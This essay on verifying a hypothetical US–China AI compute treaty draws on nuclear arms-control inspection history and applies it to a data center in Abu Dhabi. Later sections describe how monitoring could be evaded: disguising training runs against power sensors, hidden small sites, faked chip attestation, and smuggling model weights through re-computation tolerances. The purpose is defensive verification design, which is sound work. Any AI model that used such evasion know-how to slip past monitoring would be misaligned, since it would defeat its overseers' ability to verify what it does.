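The trial would test some steps better than others. Matching serial numbers and protecting a tenant's secrets would be similar in Texas and Abu Dhabi, but getting permission would differ, because a visit to Texas needs one host government's consent and a visit to Abu Dhabi needs the cooperation of two governments. The Abu Dhabi campus may be harder to open to inspectors, particularly if the Emirati authorities move military computing there. Soviet inspectors faced similarly complicated consent requirements when they checked American missile bases in Western Europe.

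The terms of the trial could reduce the risk that it replaces inspections inside the United States and China. China could open a site that a Chinese company runs abroad, such as one in Malaysia, to American inspectors on the same terms. The two governments could also agree beforehand that if the inspectors reached a set detection rate, each would open a first site at home by a fixed date. China would then have a reason to take the trial seriously, and the United States would visibly break a promise if it refused to open a site in Texas.

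## What nuclear inspections show about checking a rival's sites on foreign soil

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in December 1987, let Soviet inspectors check American missile bases in Western Europe. An AI treaty would need a very similar arrangement in Abu Dhabi. The INF Treaty required both countries to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers within three years. By May 1991, they had eliminated 1,846 Soviet and 846 American missiles, according to Richter's *Implementing the INF-Treaty*.

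The European bases mattered more to that treaty than Abu Dhabi would to an AI treaty. According to Richter, all 429 deployed American missiles were in Western Europe, along with a few spares, and together these made up 53 percent of the American missiles on the treaty's first list. Inspectors who visited only those bases would have seen every American missile that was ready for use. China would learn much less from visiting only Abu Dhabi, since most American computing power is in the United States.

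### The list that inspectors checked

Under the *INF Treaty* (U.S. Department of State, 1987), each side first gave the other a list of its missiles, launchers and related sites as of 1 November 1987. Both updated their lists when the treaty took effect and every six months afterwards, and reported the destruction of each missile within 48 hours. Missiles could be only at listed sites or in transit between them, so a missile anywhere else was a violation, regardless of the explanation.

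In the summer of 1988, each side had 60 days to visit nearly all of the other's listed sites and check the starting figures. After that, each could make up to 20 short-notice inspections a year for three years, 15 a year for the next five, and 10 a year for the last five, for a total of 185 over 13 years. Neither side could use more than half of its yearly quota in any one host country.

### One visit to an English air base

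Britain had two bases that the treaty covered, RAF Greenham Common and RAF Molesworth, according to Hansard (1988), the official record of the British Parliament. A short-notice inspection there went like this:

1. At least 16 hours before landing, Moscow told Washington when the team would arrive and who was on it. Washington passed this to London at once. Moscow did not yet have to name the base.
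2. The team landed at Greenham Common, which was also Britain's point of entry. American escorts met the inspectors, and Britain could nominate escorts of its own. American and British officials examined the team's equipment and could impound anything the inspection did not require.
3. Between four and 24 hours after the scheduled arrival, the team leader named the base. The Americans then had one hour to stop missiles and launchers from leaving it and nine hours to get the team there, along a route that Britain chose.
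4. The escorts told the inspectors how many missiles and launchers were at the base and gave them a diagram showing where. Up to ten inspectors had 24 hours to test this account. They could guard the exits, search vehicles, and look inside any space large enough to hold a banned item. If they wanted a photograph, an escort took it with the inspectors' instant camera, and each side kept a print.
5. Within two hours of finishing, the inspectors gave the escorts a written report in English and Russian. The Americans could add comments. Both sides signed the report and kept a copy.

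The inspection report contained only facts. Richter notes that neither the inspectors nor the escorts could judge whether the treaty had been broken, because the governments kept that decision for themselves. The cover of Harahan's *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, a history of the American inspection agency, shows an American captain and a Soviet colonel signing one of these reports in May 1991, after the Soviets destroyed their last SS-20, the missile that had most worried Western Europe.

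This format would suit the skeptical Chinese official. She would receive a count made by her own inspectors and signed by an American, so Washington could not easily dispute the numbers later, though the two governments could still argue about what they meant.

Soviet inspections in Britain were infrequent, with eight carried out during five trips by November 1990 (Hansard, 1990). One trip, in January 1989, combined a final inspection at Molesworth with a short-notice inspection at Greenham Common. The next month, a British defense minister told Parliament that both Washington and Moscow had said they were satisfied with the system (Hansard, 1989).

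Nuclear inspectors in Britain waited to name the site they would inspect, but this did little to preserve surprise because landing at Greenham Common narrowed the choice to two bases. If the UAE had a single AI campus, the inspectors' arrival would reveal their destination. The Emirati plan to spread the campus across several sites would make inspection harder in most respects, but it would restore some surprise.

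### Who consented to what

Washington could not on its own promise Moscow access to bases in other countries, so the governments made three agreements within two weeks. The table shows what equivalent agreements for Abu Dhabi would look like.

| Agreement | Parties | What they consented to | Equivalent for Abu Dhabi |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF Treaty and its inspection rules (8 December 1987) | United States and Soviet Union | Each admits the other's inspectors at home and at its bases abroad | A US–China treaty |
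| Basing Country Agreement (11 December 1987) | United States, Belgium, Italy, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and West Germany | The hosts admit Soviet inspectors; the United States answers to Moscow for its bases | A US–UAE agreement |
| Exchange of notes (21 December 1987) | United Kingdom and Soviet Union | Britain grants inspection rights directly; Moscow promises to follow the inspection rules | A UAE–China agreement |

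The second agreement, published as the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Agreement among the United States of America and the Kingdom of Belgium* (1991), left the hosts little room to obstruct inspections. They had to issue visas within 25 days of receiving the list of inspectors and approve a flight within 90 minutes of being notified of it. They could reject an inspector only for a criminal record or a past expulsion. In return, the United States promised to get the hosts' agreement before changing the inspection rules in ways that affected them.

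In the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Exchange of Notes* (1991), the British foreign secretary, Geoffrey Howe, offered the Soviet ambassador inspection rights if Moscow promised to follow the rules strictly. The ambassador accepted the same day. Britain did not join the treaty itself. According to Hansard, a minister said the separate agreements would protect British sovereignty and security.

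Inspections still burdened the hosts. Richter reports that these countries set up new units in their armed forces and ministries, with staff on call around the clock.

The Basing Country Agreement also settled which government answers for a violation at a foreign site, a question that MIRI's draft AI treaty leaves open. The United States remained "fully responsible" to the Soviet Union for American facilities on the hosts' territory, so Moscow had one government to complain to, and Britain did not have to answer for missiles it did not control.

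That rule worked because American forces ran the bases and obeyed orders from Washington. G42, which seems to own some of the chips in Abu Dhabi, does not have to obey such orders. The United States could sensibly accept full responsibility only if it had enough control over G42 to stop a forbidden run, and the July 2026 export rule reduced that control.

G42's chips also resemble missiles that the INF Treaty left out. West Germany owned 72 shorter-range Pershing IA missiles, and Moscow wanted the treaty to cover their American-owned warheads, but Washington refused to include any third country's weapons. Chancellor Helmut Kohl broke the deadlock by declaring that West Germany would dismantle the missiles if the two superpowers carried out the treaty. Richter adds that nobody verified the destruction of the West German missiles under the INF system.

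A US–China treaty could leave the same gap. If it covered only American and Chinese chips, the UAE might promise separately that G42 would keep to the limit. China would then have only the UAE's own report on G42's chips, which might be right next to the ones Chinese inspectors were allowed to count. Chinese negotiators would have good reason to ask that the treaty cover every chip at a site, whoever owned it.

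### Living at the factory gate

The treaty also allowed permanent monitoring at one factory on each side. Andersson Sundén and colleagues write that thirty Americans lived for 13 years beside a missile plant in Votkinsk, Russia, and watched the trucks that left. Soviet monitors did the same at a plant in Magna, Utah, owned by the private company Hercules.

Votkinsk needed monitoring because it still assembled a permitted missile with a stage that looked like part of an SS-20. The Soviets had to send all large vehicles out through one gate, with at most one road and one rail line. The monitors could weigh and measure anything big enough to hold a banned missile, and use imaging equipment to see into a missile's canister. They could also have a canister opened up to eight times a year. Vehicles too small to carry a missile left without further checks.

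The United States had no plant like Votkinsk, so the treaty let Soviet inspectors monitor a factory in Utah that had once made Pershing rocket motors. They were unlikely to find much there, but the arrangement meant that neither country had to host permanent foreign inspectors without being able to station its own in the other.

A gate at the Abu Dhabi campus could record the chips going in and out, but the rule that exempted small vehicles would have to be dropped, because the smaller servers fit in a van. The gate could not show how the chips were used, because a finished model can leave through a fiber-optic cable.

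Gates suit one large campus better than several scattered sites. If the Emirati authorities spread the chips over ten sites and each site's gate needed thirty monitors, the country would host 300. The international body that enforces the chemical weapons ban has only about 100 inspectors worldwide, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues. Remote cameras and sensors would have to replace most of the human monitors.

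The factories that make AI chips would be a closer equivalent to Votkinsk, since a count there would cover the chips wherever they were later sent. Most of the leading factories are in Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its territory. China could hardly sign an agreement with Taiwan's government like the one Moscow signed with London, so counting chips at the factory gate would require an unofficial channel or an international body acting for both sides.

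### New START and what happened when visits stopped

New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons from 2011, is a better model than the INF Treaty for limiting how data centers are used. The INF Treaty banned a whole class of missile, so one surviving SS-20 was enough to prove a violation. New START allowed weapons up to a ceiling, so inspectors had to check the declared numbers. At a missile base, they could choose one deployed missile, count its warheads, and compare the total with the number the host had declared for it. An AI inspector who picked one entry from a job log and tested it would be doing much the same.

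Under New START, the United States and Russia could each make 18 inspections a year. Together they carried out 328 in the nine years before the pandemic stopped the visits in March 2020. That is about 36 a year, so both used practically their whole quota. Both must have learned something from the visits to keep making them.

The visits never resumed. In August 2022, after Western countries had imposed sanctions over the invasion of Ukraine, Russia refused to admit American inspectors. It argued that closed airspace and visa restrictions kept its inspectors from reaching the United States on equal terms. Washington disputed this, but the complaint shows that a third country can disrupt inspections by closing its airspace. Chinese inspectors bound for Abu Dhabi would need flight routes and transit visas that remained available in a crisis.

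In February 2023, President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START, though Moscow said it would keep to the treaty's numerical limits. The United States then stopped sharing its half-yearly data. For the treaty's last three years, each country had to rely on its own intelligence and the other's word. New START expired in February 2026 with no replacement.

The INF Treaty's missile ban had no end date, but its inspection rights lasted only 13 years, until 2001. After that, Washington accused Russia of building a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied. In February 2019 the United States gave six months' notice of withdrawal, according to the Atomic Archive's copy of the *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*. Inspections might not have settled the dispute, because they had covered only listed sites. Still, an AI treaty should not let inspection rights expire before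 its limits do, especially because better chips make cheating easier.

### Two sets of instruments

A 1974 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons of explosive power, a limit that nobody could check by counting either. For years, the United States estimated the size of Soviet tests from distant earthquake sensors, and the two countries disagreed about how to convert the tremors into kilotons.

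In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union tried measuring nuclear tests together. Soviet scientists went to the Nevada test site in August, and American scientists went to the Soviet site at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, in September. Both teams measured the power of each explosion with their own instruments. The Americans put a cable in a hole near the bomb and estimated the size of the explosion from how fast the shock wave crushed the cable. Two years later the countries agreed on new rules that allowed on-site measurement, and the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty came into force.

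This experiment is the best precedent for a limit on total FLOP, which inspectors would also have to estimate. An American and a Chinese team could each bring their own power meters and other instruments to Abu Dhabi and measure the same harmless training run. The operator would know the run's true size but would reveal it only after both teams had written down their estimates.

A test run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take the first 200-megawatt block about four hours. It would be large enough to measure and far below the hypothetical limit of 10²⁶ FLOP. If both teams came within 20 percent of the true figure, the treaty could treat readings below 0.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP as probably legal and readings above 1.2 × 10²⁶ as probably illegal. Readings in between would call for a closer look at the job. Without such a test, the two governments would first discover that they disagree about measurement while arguing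 over an alleged violation.

The teams should then repeat the test with runs that the operator had deliberately disguised, as a cheat would.

### How far chips resemble missiles

Some researchers find the comparison with nuclear technology encouraging. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that training the most advanced models depends on huge, visible and expensive sites, and on equipment that few companies can make. Each of the controlled nuclear-related goods he considers has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have one to three. He concedes that his proposals would be much less compelling if developers stopped gaining from ever larger computers or learned to spread training over many sites.

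All this would help inspectors find the chips. The comparison with missiles breaks down when they ask what the chips are doing.

An SS-20 hidden at a base would be evidence on any day of the year. A training run is visible only while it lasts, unless it leaves records. Suppose that inspectors could make ten surprise visits a year to the 100,000-chip block in Abu Dhabi, which is the most that the INF Treaty allowed in one host country. A hidden missile would be there on every visit. A forbidden run would take 17 days, and the chance that at least one randomly timed visit fell within it would be:

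1 − (1 − 17/365)¹⁰ ≈ 38 percent

The real chance of catching a banned training run would be lower. INF inspectors gave 16 hours' notice before landing and then waited at least four hours to name the base, so the other side had at least 20 hours to prepare. Hiding a missile in that time meant moving a large object past satellites and, later, past inspectors at the exits. A data center operator could pause a training run and switch the chips to ordinary work within minutes. Even an inspector who arrived during the run might see only that the machines were busy.

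AI inspectors would therefore have to check past activity at the site as well as current activity. Daily hashes of the job log would stop the operator from rewriting it after hearing that a team was on its way. Inspectors would then use short-notice visits mainly to test the log, and it would matter less whether a visit happened during a violation.

The purpose of the equipment is also less clear. Andersson Sundén and colleagues contrast the nerve agent sarin, which has no civilian use, with chips that can train both medical models and cyberweapons. A limit on total FLOP would avoid part of this problem, because an inspector would need to establish a run's size but not its purpose. However, total FLOP is only a rough measure of danger. The same researchers warn that AI capabilities change every six to 24 months, whereas the chemical weapons rules of 1997 still largely work. The FLOP limit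 and the inspectors' methods would both need regular revision.

INF inspectors also had no right to search rooms or containers too small to hold a banned item. A data center has no useful equivalent to this rule, because every rack can take part in a forbidden run. The European bases held one government's weapons, while the Abu Dhabi site would hold the data of many customers who had no agreement with Beijing. Hercules in Utah shows that a government can bring foreign monitors to a private company's gate, but those monitors studied vehicles, not the company's records.

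The INF Treaty relied on satellites and other national intelligence to check for undeclared sites, and it forbade both sides to interfere with them. For the first three years, either side could ask the other, up to six times a year, to open the roofs of certain missile garages within six hours so that satellites could look inside. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* likewise separates checking the declared uses of chips from making sure that there are no undeclared ones. Satellites should find a gigawatt campus, but a hidden site of a few thousand chips would be much harder to pick out from other industrial buildings. Even with the roof open, satellites could not show what the chips at either site were computing.

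### China as an inspected country

China has accepted foreign inspectors for decades, mostly from international bodies. It joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992 as one of five recognized nuclear powers, so the treaty does not require it to accept inspections. It has still offered some civilian nuclear sites to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which picks the ones to inspect, but it keeps its weapons sites closed.

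The Chemical Weapons Convention goes further because its rules apply to great powers too. China has been a member since the convention took effect in 1997 and has received several hundred inspections, many at industrial plants. These inspections are closer to data center inspection than anything in the INF Treaty, because inspectors enter working businesses with commercial secrets.

The convention also covers a three-party arrangement in China, somewhat like the one Abu Dhabi would need. Japan's army left chemical weapons in China at the end of the Second World War. Japan must destroy them, China must cooperate as the host country, and international inspectors check the work. China therefore has experience hosting work that another government must do under a treaty.

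In 1993, American officials claimed that a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. China eventually agreed to an inspection at the Saudi port of Dammam, where American experts advised the Saudis. The inspectors found none of the chemicals, and the United States declined to apologize. The episode shows that China can agree to an inspection in a Gulf state when it wants to clear its name. It may also explain why Chinese negotiators would want to know in advance what Washington would do if inspectors found nothing.

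China has never accepted American inspections under a nuclear arms limit. It has refused repeated American requests to join talks with Russia, saying that the two countries with by far the largest arsenals should reduce them first. Outside estimates for 2025 put China's arsenal at about 600 warheads and the American military stockpile at about 3,700. In 2020, a senior Chinese arms control official said that China would gladly join if the United States came down to China's level. In July 2024, Beijing suspended its arms control talks with Washington to protest American weapons sales to Taiwan.

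An AI treaty might avoid part of that objection. A single limit on the size of training runs would restrict the United States more than China, because the United States has more computing power. The INF Treaty also set equal limits that required more of one side. The Soviet Union had to destroy more than twice as many missiles as the United States so that both would end with none of the banned missiles, an arrangement Richter calls reciprocity of results. China might still object to the inspections themselves, because a weaker country may want to hide how far behind it is.

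Attitudes to foreign inspection can change. The Soviet Union agreed in principle to intrusive inspections in October 1986, only 14 months before it signed the INF Treaty. China's record suggests that it would admit an international team more readily than American officials. This complicates the case for pairing American and Chinese inspectors in Abu Dhabi. Paired inspections would do the most to convince Beijing about American sites, but China has the least experience of accepting them on its own territory.

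### What China would have to open

The 1987 INF Treaty gave both sides the same inspection rights. American inspectors could visit Soviet bases in East Germany and Czechoslovakia, and Soviet inspectors could visit the American base at Greenham Common in England. Both countries also opened listed sites on their own territory, so trading visits to a US-run data center in Abu Dhabi for visits to a Chinese-run one in Malaysia would cover only a small part of what the treaty covered.

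A comparable bargain would require China to list its large data centers, let Americans count the chips, and accept surprise visits. American officials would care especially about sites with Chinese-made chips, such as Huawei's, because American export records don't show how many exist. China would have to reveal the output of an industry it is building partly to escape American controls.

China would also have to reveal its American chips. Some may have been smuggled in, and an inventory of their serial numbers would help Washington trace the sellers. The INF Treaty's confidentiality rule would not prevent this, because it barred inspectors from publishing what they learned but let their government use it. Beijing would probably demand that the United States promise not to use treaty inspections to enforce export controls. Congress might resist, since that would mean ignoring evidence of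 a crime.

Equal inspection quotas could cause another dispute. Richter counts 133 Soviet sites and 33 American ones. In the first year, 20 short-notice visits were enough to cover 61 percent of the American sites but only 15 percent of the Soviet ones. If the United States had more large data centers than China, equal quotas would favor the American inspectors. China could ask for visits in proportion to each country's chips.

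The 1987 negotiators named an old Pershing plant in Utah to balance Votkinsk. If China had no foreign campus as large as the one in Abu Dhabi, the treaty could likewise name a site in China to balance Abu Dhabi. That site would be more useful to Washington than the Utah plant was to Moscow, because Chinese companies would still be using it.

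## What inspectors could check without learning the site's secrets

Whichever country opened a site first would want foreign inspectors to confirm a few agreed facts and learn nothing else. This is hard at an AI data center because the machines inspectors need to check also hold companies' unreleased models and their customers' data. For the imagined treaty limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, inspectors would want to confirm that the declared chips are present and have not moved, that no hidden hall holds more of them, that the site did no more computing than it declared, and that none of that computing was a forbidden training run.

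*Verifying International Agreements on AI* groups the ways of checking such facts into six layers. The three technical layers use security features built into the chips, taps that inspectors attach to the network cables, and sensors they place outside the chips to measure physical quantities such as power. The other three depend on people, through whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and the work of national intelligence agencies. According to the paper, written in July 2025, any one layer could eventually verify compliance by itself, but a determined government would probably be able to get around the three technical layers until research advances a good deal. Tests published in 2026 now give some idea of how well the sensors work.

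| Agreed fact | Method | What the method exposes | Readiness in late 2026 | Whose equipment the result depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declared chips are present | Inspectors check serial numbers on a random sample of racks and see the machines run | Chip models, numbers and part of the layout | Usable now | Inspectors' own tools; chip makers' production records |
| Chips have not moved | Seals, cameras and repeat visits; signed location reports | Staff movements, deliveries and repairs | Seals and cameras usable now; location reports in development | Suppliers of the seals and cameras; Nvidia for location reports |
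| No hidden hall | Inspectors walk the site and compare it with plans and power supply; satellites look elsewhere | Floor plan, including other tenants' areas | Usable now at a declared site; weak for small sites elsewhere | Each country's own satellites |
| Total compute matches the declaration | Power meters, combined with re-running samples of declared work | Power use over time; sampled code and data | Tested on single chips | Both sides' meters; the computers that re-run the work |
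| No forbidden training run | Sensors that recognize training; re-running samples from the job log | Detailed chip activity; sampled code and data | Tested on single chips and in simulation | Sensor suppliers; the computers that re-run the work |

### Counting racks by sample

A 1-gigawatt site would hold about 500,000 chips in 7,000 racks, the cabinets that house the servers, assuming 72 chips per rack and, as before, 2 kilowatts per chip. Inspectors could learn nearly as much by reading the serial numbers of a random sample of chips as by reading all of them, which could take weeks.

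Suppose that 1 percent of the racks, or 70 of them, are missing or altered, and the inspectors choose 290 racks at random:

chance of finding at least one bad rack ≈ 1 − (1 − 0.01)²⁹⁰ ≈ 95 percent

At ten minutes a rack, one pair of inspectors would need about 48 hours to check the sample. Five pairs could finish in ten hours, well within the 24 hours that the INF Treaty allowed a ten-person team.

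The number of racks inspectors need to check depends on the share of bad racks they want to be able to detect, and hardly at all on the size of the site. The first 200-megawatt block in Abu Dhabi would have only about 1,400 racks, but inspectors would still need to check about 270 of them to detect a discrepancy affecting 1 percent. At the full gigawatt site, they would need to check about 1,800 to detect a discrepancy affecting as few as 10 racks.

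For a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, 1 percent is probably strict enough. Seventy racks hold about 5,000 chips, which would need 11 months to reach the limit at the chip speed assumed earlier. Under MIRI's proposed ban at 10²⁴ FLOP, the same chips would reach the limit in less than four days, so inspectors would want a much larger sample.

Neither government should control which racks are picked. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a digital coin flip for a related purpose. Each side commits to a secret number, then both reveal their numbers, and a computer combines them into a result that neither side could have chosen. The two governments could pick racks in the same way.

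Inspectors also need to examine labels for tampering and confirm that the equipment works, as Avellar and Grunewald (2026) recommend in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*. They describe an American indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors alleged that the men had prepared non-working replicas to stand in for servers already shipped to China.

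*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as "currently deployable", though too labor-intensive to provide continuous monitoring. But a chip count, or a sample that matches the inventory, confirms only that the chips are there, not how the operator used them. A gigawatt site could finish a forbidden training run in about three and a half days with every rack in place.

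### Chips that stay put and halls nobody declared

Seals and cameras can show whether anyone has removed equipment between inspectors' visits. The International Atomic Energy Agency already puts cameras in containers that reveal tampering. Avellar and Grunewald suggest placing each camera within view of another and adding laser scanners that detect movement across a boundary. They rate fixed cameras as moderately effective and visits as highly effective.

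Monitors would need a rule for repairs. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing center, where staff replaced about 0.45 percent a year. At that rate, the first block in Abu Dhabi would need about 450 replacements a year, more than one a day. The operator could keep the broken chips in a sealed store until the next inspection.

A cheaper check is to ask the owner to present a particular chip. Avellar and Grunewald propose that American officials pick a serial number at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to deliver that chip to a nearby US embassy or similar office. A treaty could instead use an office that both sides staff. Delivering the chip would reveal almost nothing about what it had been used for, because its main memory loses its contents without power. Nobody yet uses this method to enforce chip export controls, but Avellar and Grunewald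 expect it to be highly effective.

Inspectors can fairly easily rule out a hidden hall at a declared site by walking through the buildings and comparing the floor space, cooling and power lines with the plans. Hidden sites elsewhere are harder to rule out. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, conclude that finding them is the first part of verification to fail as a treaty's limit gets lower. They estimate that satellites can reliably detect sites of about 10 megawatts or more.

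A site just below that size would need roughly a year to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, so the imagined treaty could still work with one or two such sites if they did not pool their work. If the limit were 10²⁴ FLOP, each site could exceed it in days.

Ownership records would narrow the search. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to particular companies. It has located the buildings that hold about 15 percent of the total, though it looked only for large ones. Another 1.1 million chips can be attributed to China but not to a particular owner. National declarations would help most with those chips.

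### What a power meter can establish

Every calculation uses energy, so a meter on a data center's supply cable provides some evidence of how much computing took place. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, start from a simple relationship:

energy used = number of operations × energy per operation + overhead

Inspectors can measure only total energy use. The energy per operation depends on the kind of calculation and how the operator runs the chips, and the overhead also varies. Very different amounts of computing can therefore produce the same meter reading.

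Kimpson and colleagues measured these ranges on Nvidia's A100, an older chip. They then calculated the most undeclared work that could go undetected even with a perfect meter, as a share of what the chips could do in the same period. In the worst case the figure was 116 percent, so the meter alone ruled out almost nothing. The share can exceed 100 percent because chips can do more operations per second when they use less precise numbers. The figure fell to 5.9 percent when the inspectors could also re-run the declared work and the operator accepted the strictest conditions.

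Even 5.9 percent is a lot at a large site. The 100,000 chips in Abu Dhabi's first block could perform about 7.1×10²⁷ FLOP in a year at their peak speed:

0.059 × 7.1×10²⁷ ≈ 4.2×10²⁶ FLOP

That is enough for four forbidden runs. The estimate is deliberately cautious, and newer chips may behave differently. At a site with 10,000 chips, the same uncertainty would amount to less than half a forbidden run per year. Power meters could therefore provide much of the monitoring at small sites, while large sites would need closer checks on what the chips were doing.

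### Recognizing a training run

In a large training run, the chips calculate together and then exchange results, so their power use rises and falls about once a second. Power use is less regular during inference, when a finished model answers requests.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested whether a single meter for a whole data center could pick up this rhythm. In simulations, a meter taking at least two readings a second detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs, with false alarms 1 percent of the time. When simulated operators tried to hide their training, the best disguise escaped a full day of monitoring 13 percent of the time, but in small training experiments it required 93 to 267 percent more computation to get the same result. These figures are encouraging, but nobody has tried the method on a real data center.

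A sensor next to the chip can reveal more. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cable of one Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings. Their software distinguished training from inference and from non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even for models absent from its training data. They then tried four ways of disguising training. After they added a special rule for the one that was hardest to detect, the software caught at least 98 percent of the disguised training.

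Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, trained software only on recordings of work that an operator might declare, so that it would flag anything that looked different. The software caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

The recordings of declared work were the weak point. When they were incomplete or contained training, the monitor sometimes missed hidden training. Kimpson recommends that inspectors witness the recording sessions and regularly test the monitor with known training work.

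His experiment used one chip and a very small model. If 100,000 chips each had a monitor with the same false alarm rate, inspectors would face about 11,000 false alarms an hour. A forbidden run would set off thousands of monitors at once for days, so inspectors could ignore isolated alarms. Nobody has tested whether the false alarms would stay isolated, and a sudden change in customer demand might trigger many at the same time.

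Detecting training also doesn't show whether it is legal, because the imagined treaty allows any run below 10²⁶ FLOP, and the companies in Abu Dhabi would probably do many of these. The sensors would be most useful in halls the operator had declared for inference only, where any training would be a violation.

Scher and Thiergart suggest a physical way to restrict such halls to inference. The operator would divide the chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The slow links could carry a model's text answers but not the large volumes of data that chips exchange in training. On the earlier assumptions, one group alone would need about 37 years to reach the limit. Inspectors would have to check the cables and network equipment but would not need to see any code. Scher and Thiergart think minor changes to existing technology would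 probably be enough.

### Why a signed report proves little to Beijing

Inspectors could also use attestation, in which a chip sends a cryptographically signed statement about its identity, its location or the software it is running. Each chip signs with a private key that should never leave it, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Nvidia designs the chips and issues the certificates that show which keys belong to genuine chips.

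A signed reply can also help establish where a chip is. A server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the answer. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a round trip of five milliseconds or less means the chip is at most 500 kilometers away. According to Avellar and Grunewald, Nvidia is building such a system using servers it runs itself, and it will reportedly appear first on Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

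Washington would learn a lot from these reports, since a smuggler without access to a chip's key could not easily produce a valid signature. A Chinese official would worry instead about Nvidia, an American company, and the Americans who help run the site, because the US government could order both to cooperate in a violation. If she thought they could produce a valid signature for a false statement, the signature would add no more to her confidence than the operator's own certificate did, even without evidence that Nvidia had ever signed something false.

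The same difficulty affects any check that runs inside a chip. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) notes that trusted execution environments, sealed areas of a chip that protect the work inside them, require users to trust the hardware vendor. Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted a chip's private key could fake its location.

China could ask to examine the chip's design, but even a thorough examination might not show that the chip can be trusted. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey of ways to verify chip design and manufacture, which found that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. American inspectors would have the same problem if a Huawei chip signed a report about a Chinese data center.

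### Instruments from both sides

Each government could bring its own instruments, as the Americans and Soviets did when they measured nuclear tests in 1988, so that China would not have to trust an American meter. A Chinese meter and an American meter on the same power cable should give the same reading. If the readings differ, the inspectors can swap the meters or add a third.

The operator might worry that a Chinese meter contained a hidden microphone or transmitter. Randomly selecting from duplicate meters would reduce that risk. China could deliver ten identical meters, and the Americans could install one and take apart five others. If China had altered half of the meters, the chance that all five dismantled meters were clean would be 1 in 252. If it had altered only one, the Americans would have a 50 percent chance of finding it and a 10 percent chance of installing it.

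Taking a monitoring device apart is a useful check only if it would reveal an alteration. A metal seal or a simple current sensor is much easier to examine than a computer chip, so the parties should prefer simple devices where they are adequate. Seals and cameras are therefore the easiest to agree on, but they show only where the site's equipment is.

Network taps would reveal more about how a site uses its chips. Cankaya and colleagues propose putting a device on every cable that connects a data center to the outside world. The device would let traffic through and send inspectors only hashes of it. Inspectors could later choose some of the hashes at random, and the operator would have to send the matching data to a separate, secure facility for checking. If the operator had misreported one record in a thousand, checking 3,200 random records would have a 96 percent chance of exposing the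 misreporting.

Glass splitters would copy the light in the cables, so the operator could see everything sent to the inspectors and each side could check the other's calculations. Neither side would have to trust the other's processors. The designers expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

So far they have only simulated parts of the design. They also assume that the data center has no other outside connection, which guards and inspectors would have to ensure. The taps would record only what entered and left the building, so a training run whose results stayed inside might not appear in the records. To catch it, inspectors would need more taps between the chips, or the power measurements described above.

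### Re-running the work

Re-running a sample of the declared work is the most direct way to check what the chips did. It tests whether the operator's declared code and data produce the recorded results. Inspectors can also measure how much energy the declared work should have taken and compare that with the power meter readings.

Both governments would have to trust the computers that re-run the work. They could buy chips on the open market, choose among them at random, and keep them in a room that both sides guard. They could also each supply a set of computers and compare the results. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* describes a version of this in which several providers repeat the same work and a referee settles any disagreement. This method requires only one provider to be honest. The referee can find the first step where two results differ and repeat only that step, which takes far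 less computing than repeating the whole job.

The comparison works best if the same job gives exactly the same result each time. AI results often vary slightly because rounding depends on the order in which the chips add numbers. Cankaya and colleagues report that inference can already be made repeatable if the hardware, software and grouping of requests stay the same. They add that in April 2026 the Chinese developer DeepSeek published software meant to make its own large model's results repeatable without slowing it much. A verification system that used this software would be partly Chinese-built, though American engineers would want to examine the software first.

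Until results are exactly repeatable, inspectors have to accept small differences when they repeat a computation. Cankaya and colleagues regard this tolerance as the biggest remaining gap in their design. In their worst case, someone could hide enough data in the differences to smuggle a finished model out of a very large site in under three days.

### Managed access in both directions

Managed access at the Abu Dhabi site has to protect the tenants' models, the customers' data, the site's design, and the inspecting country's methods.

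A finished model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte and would fit on a drive smaller than a matchbox. Inspectors should therefore not carry storage devices in or out, or connect anything to a server without the operator's agreement. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a host cover sensitive displays, log off computers and limit inspectors to a random selection of rooms. A data center could do the same and open only the 290 racks in the sample.

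The sensors themselves could leak secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that researchers have used physical signals from chips to work out the structure of AI models and even reconstruct users' text. A meter for the whole building would reveal much less than a probe on each chip, but the evidence that it would detect training comes only from simulations.

The parties could try slowing the probes down as a compromise. Gargiulo and Kulp found that their software worked almost as well when they kept only one in every 256 measurements. Inspectors could use the slowest sensor that still detected training, keep its recordings in a sealed box at the site, and report only the alarms. Both sides would then have to examine the box.

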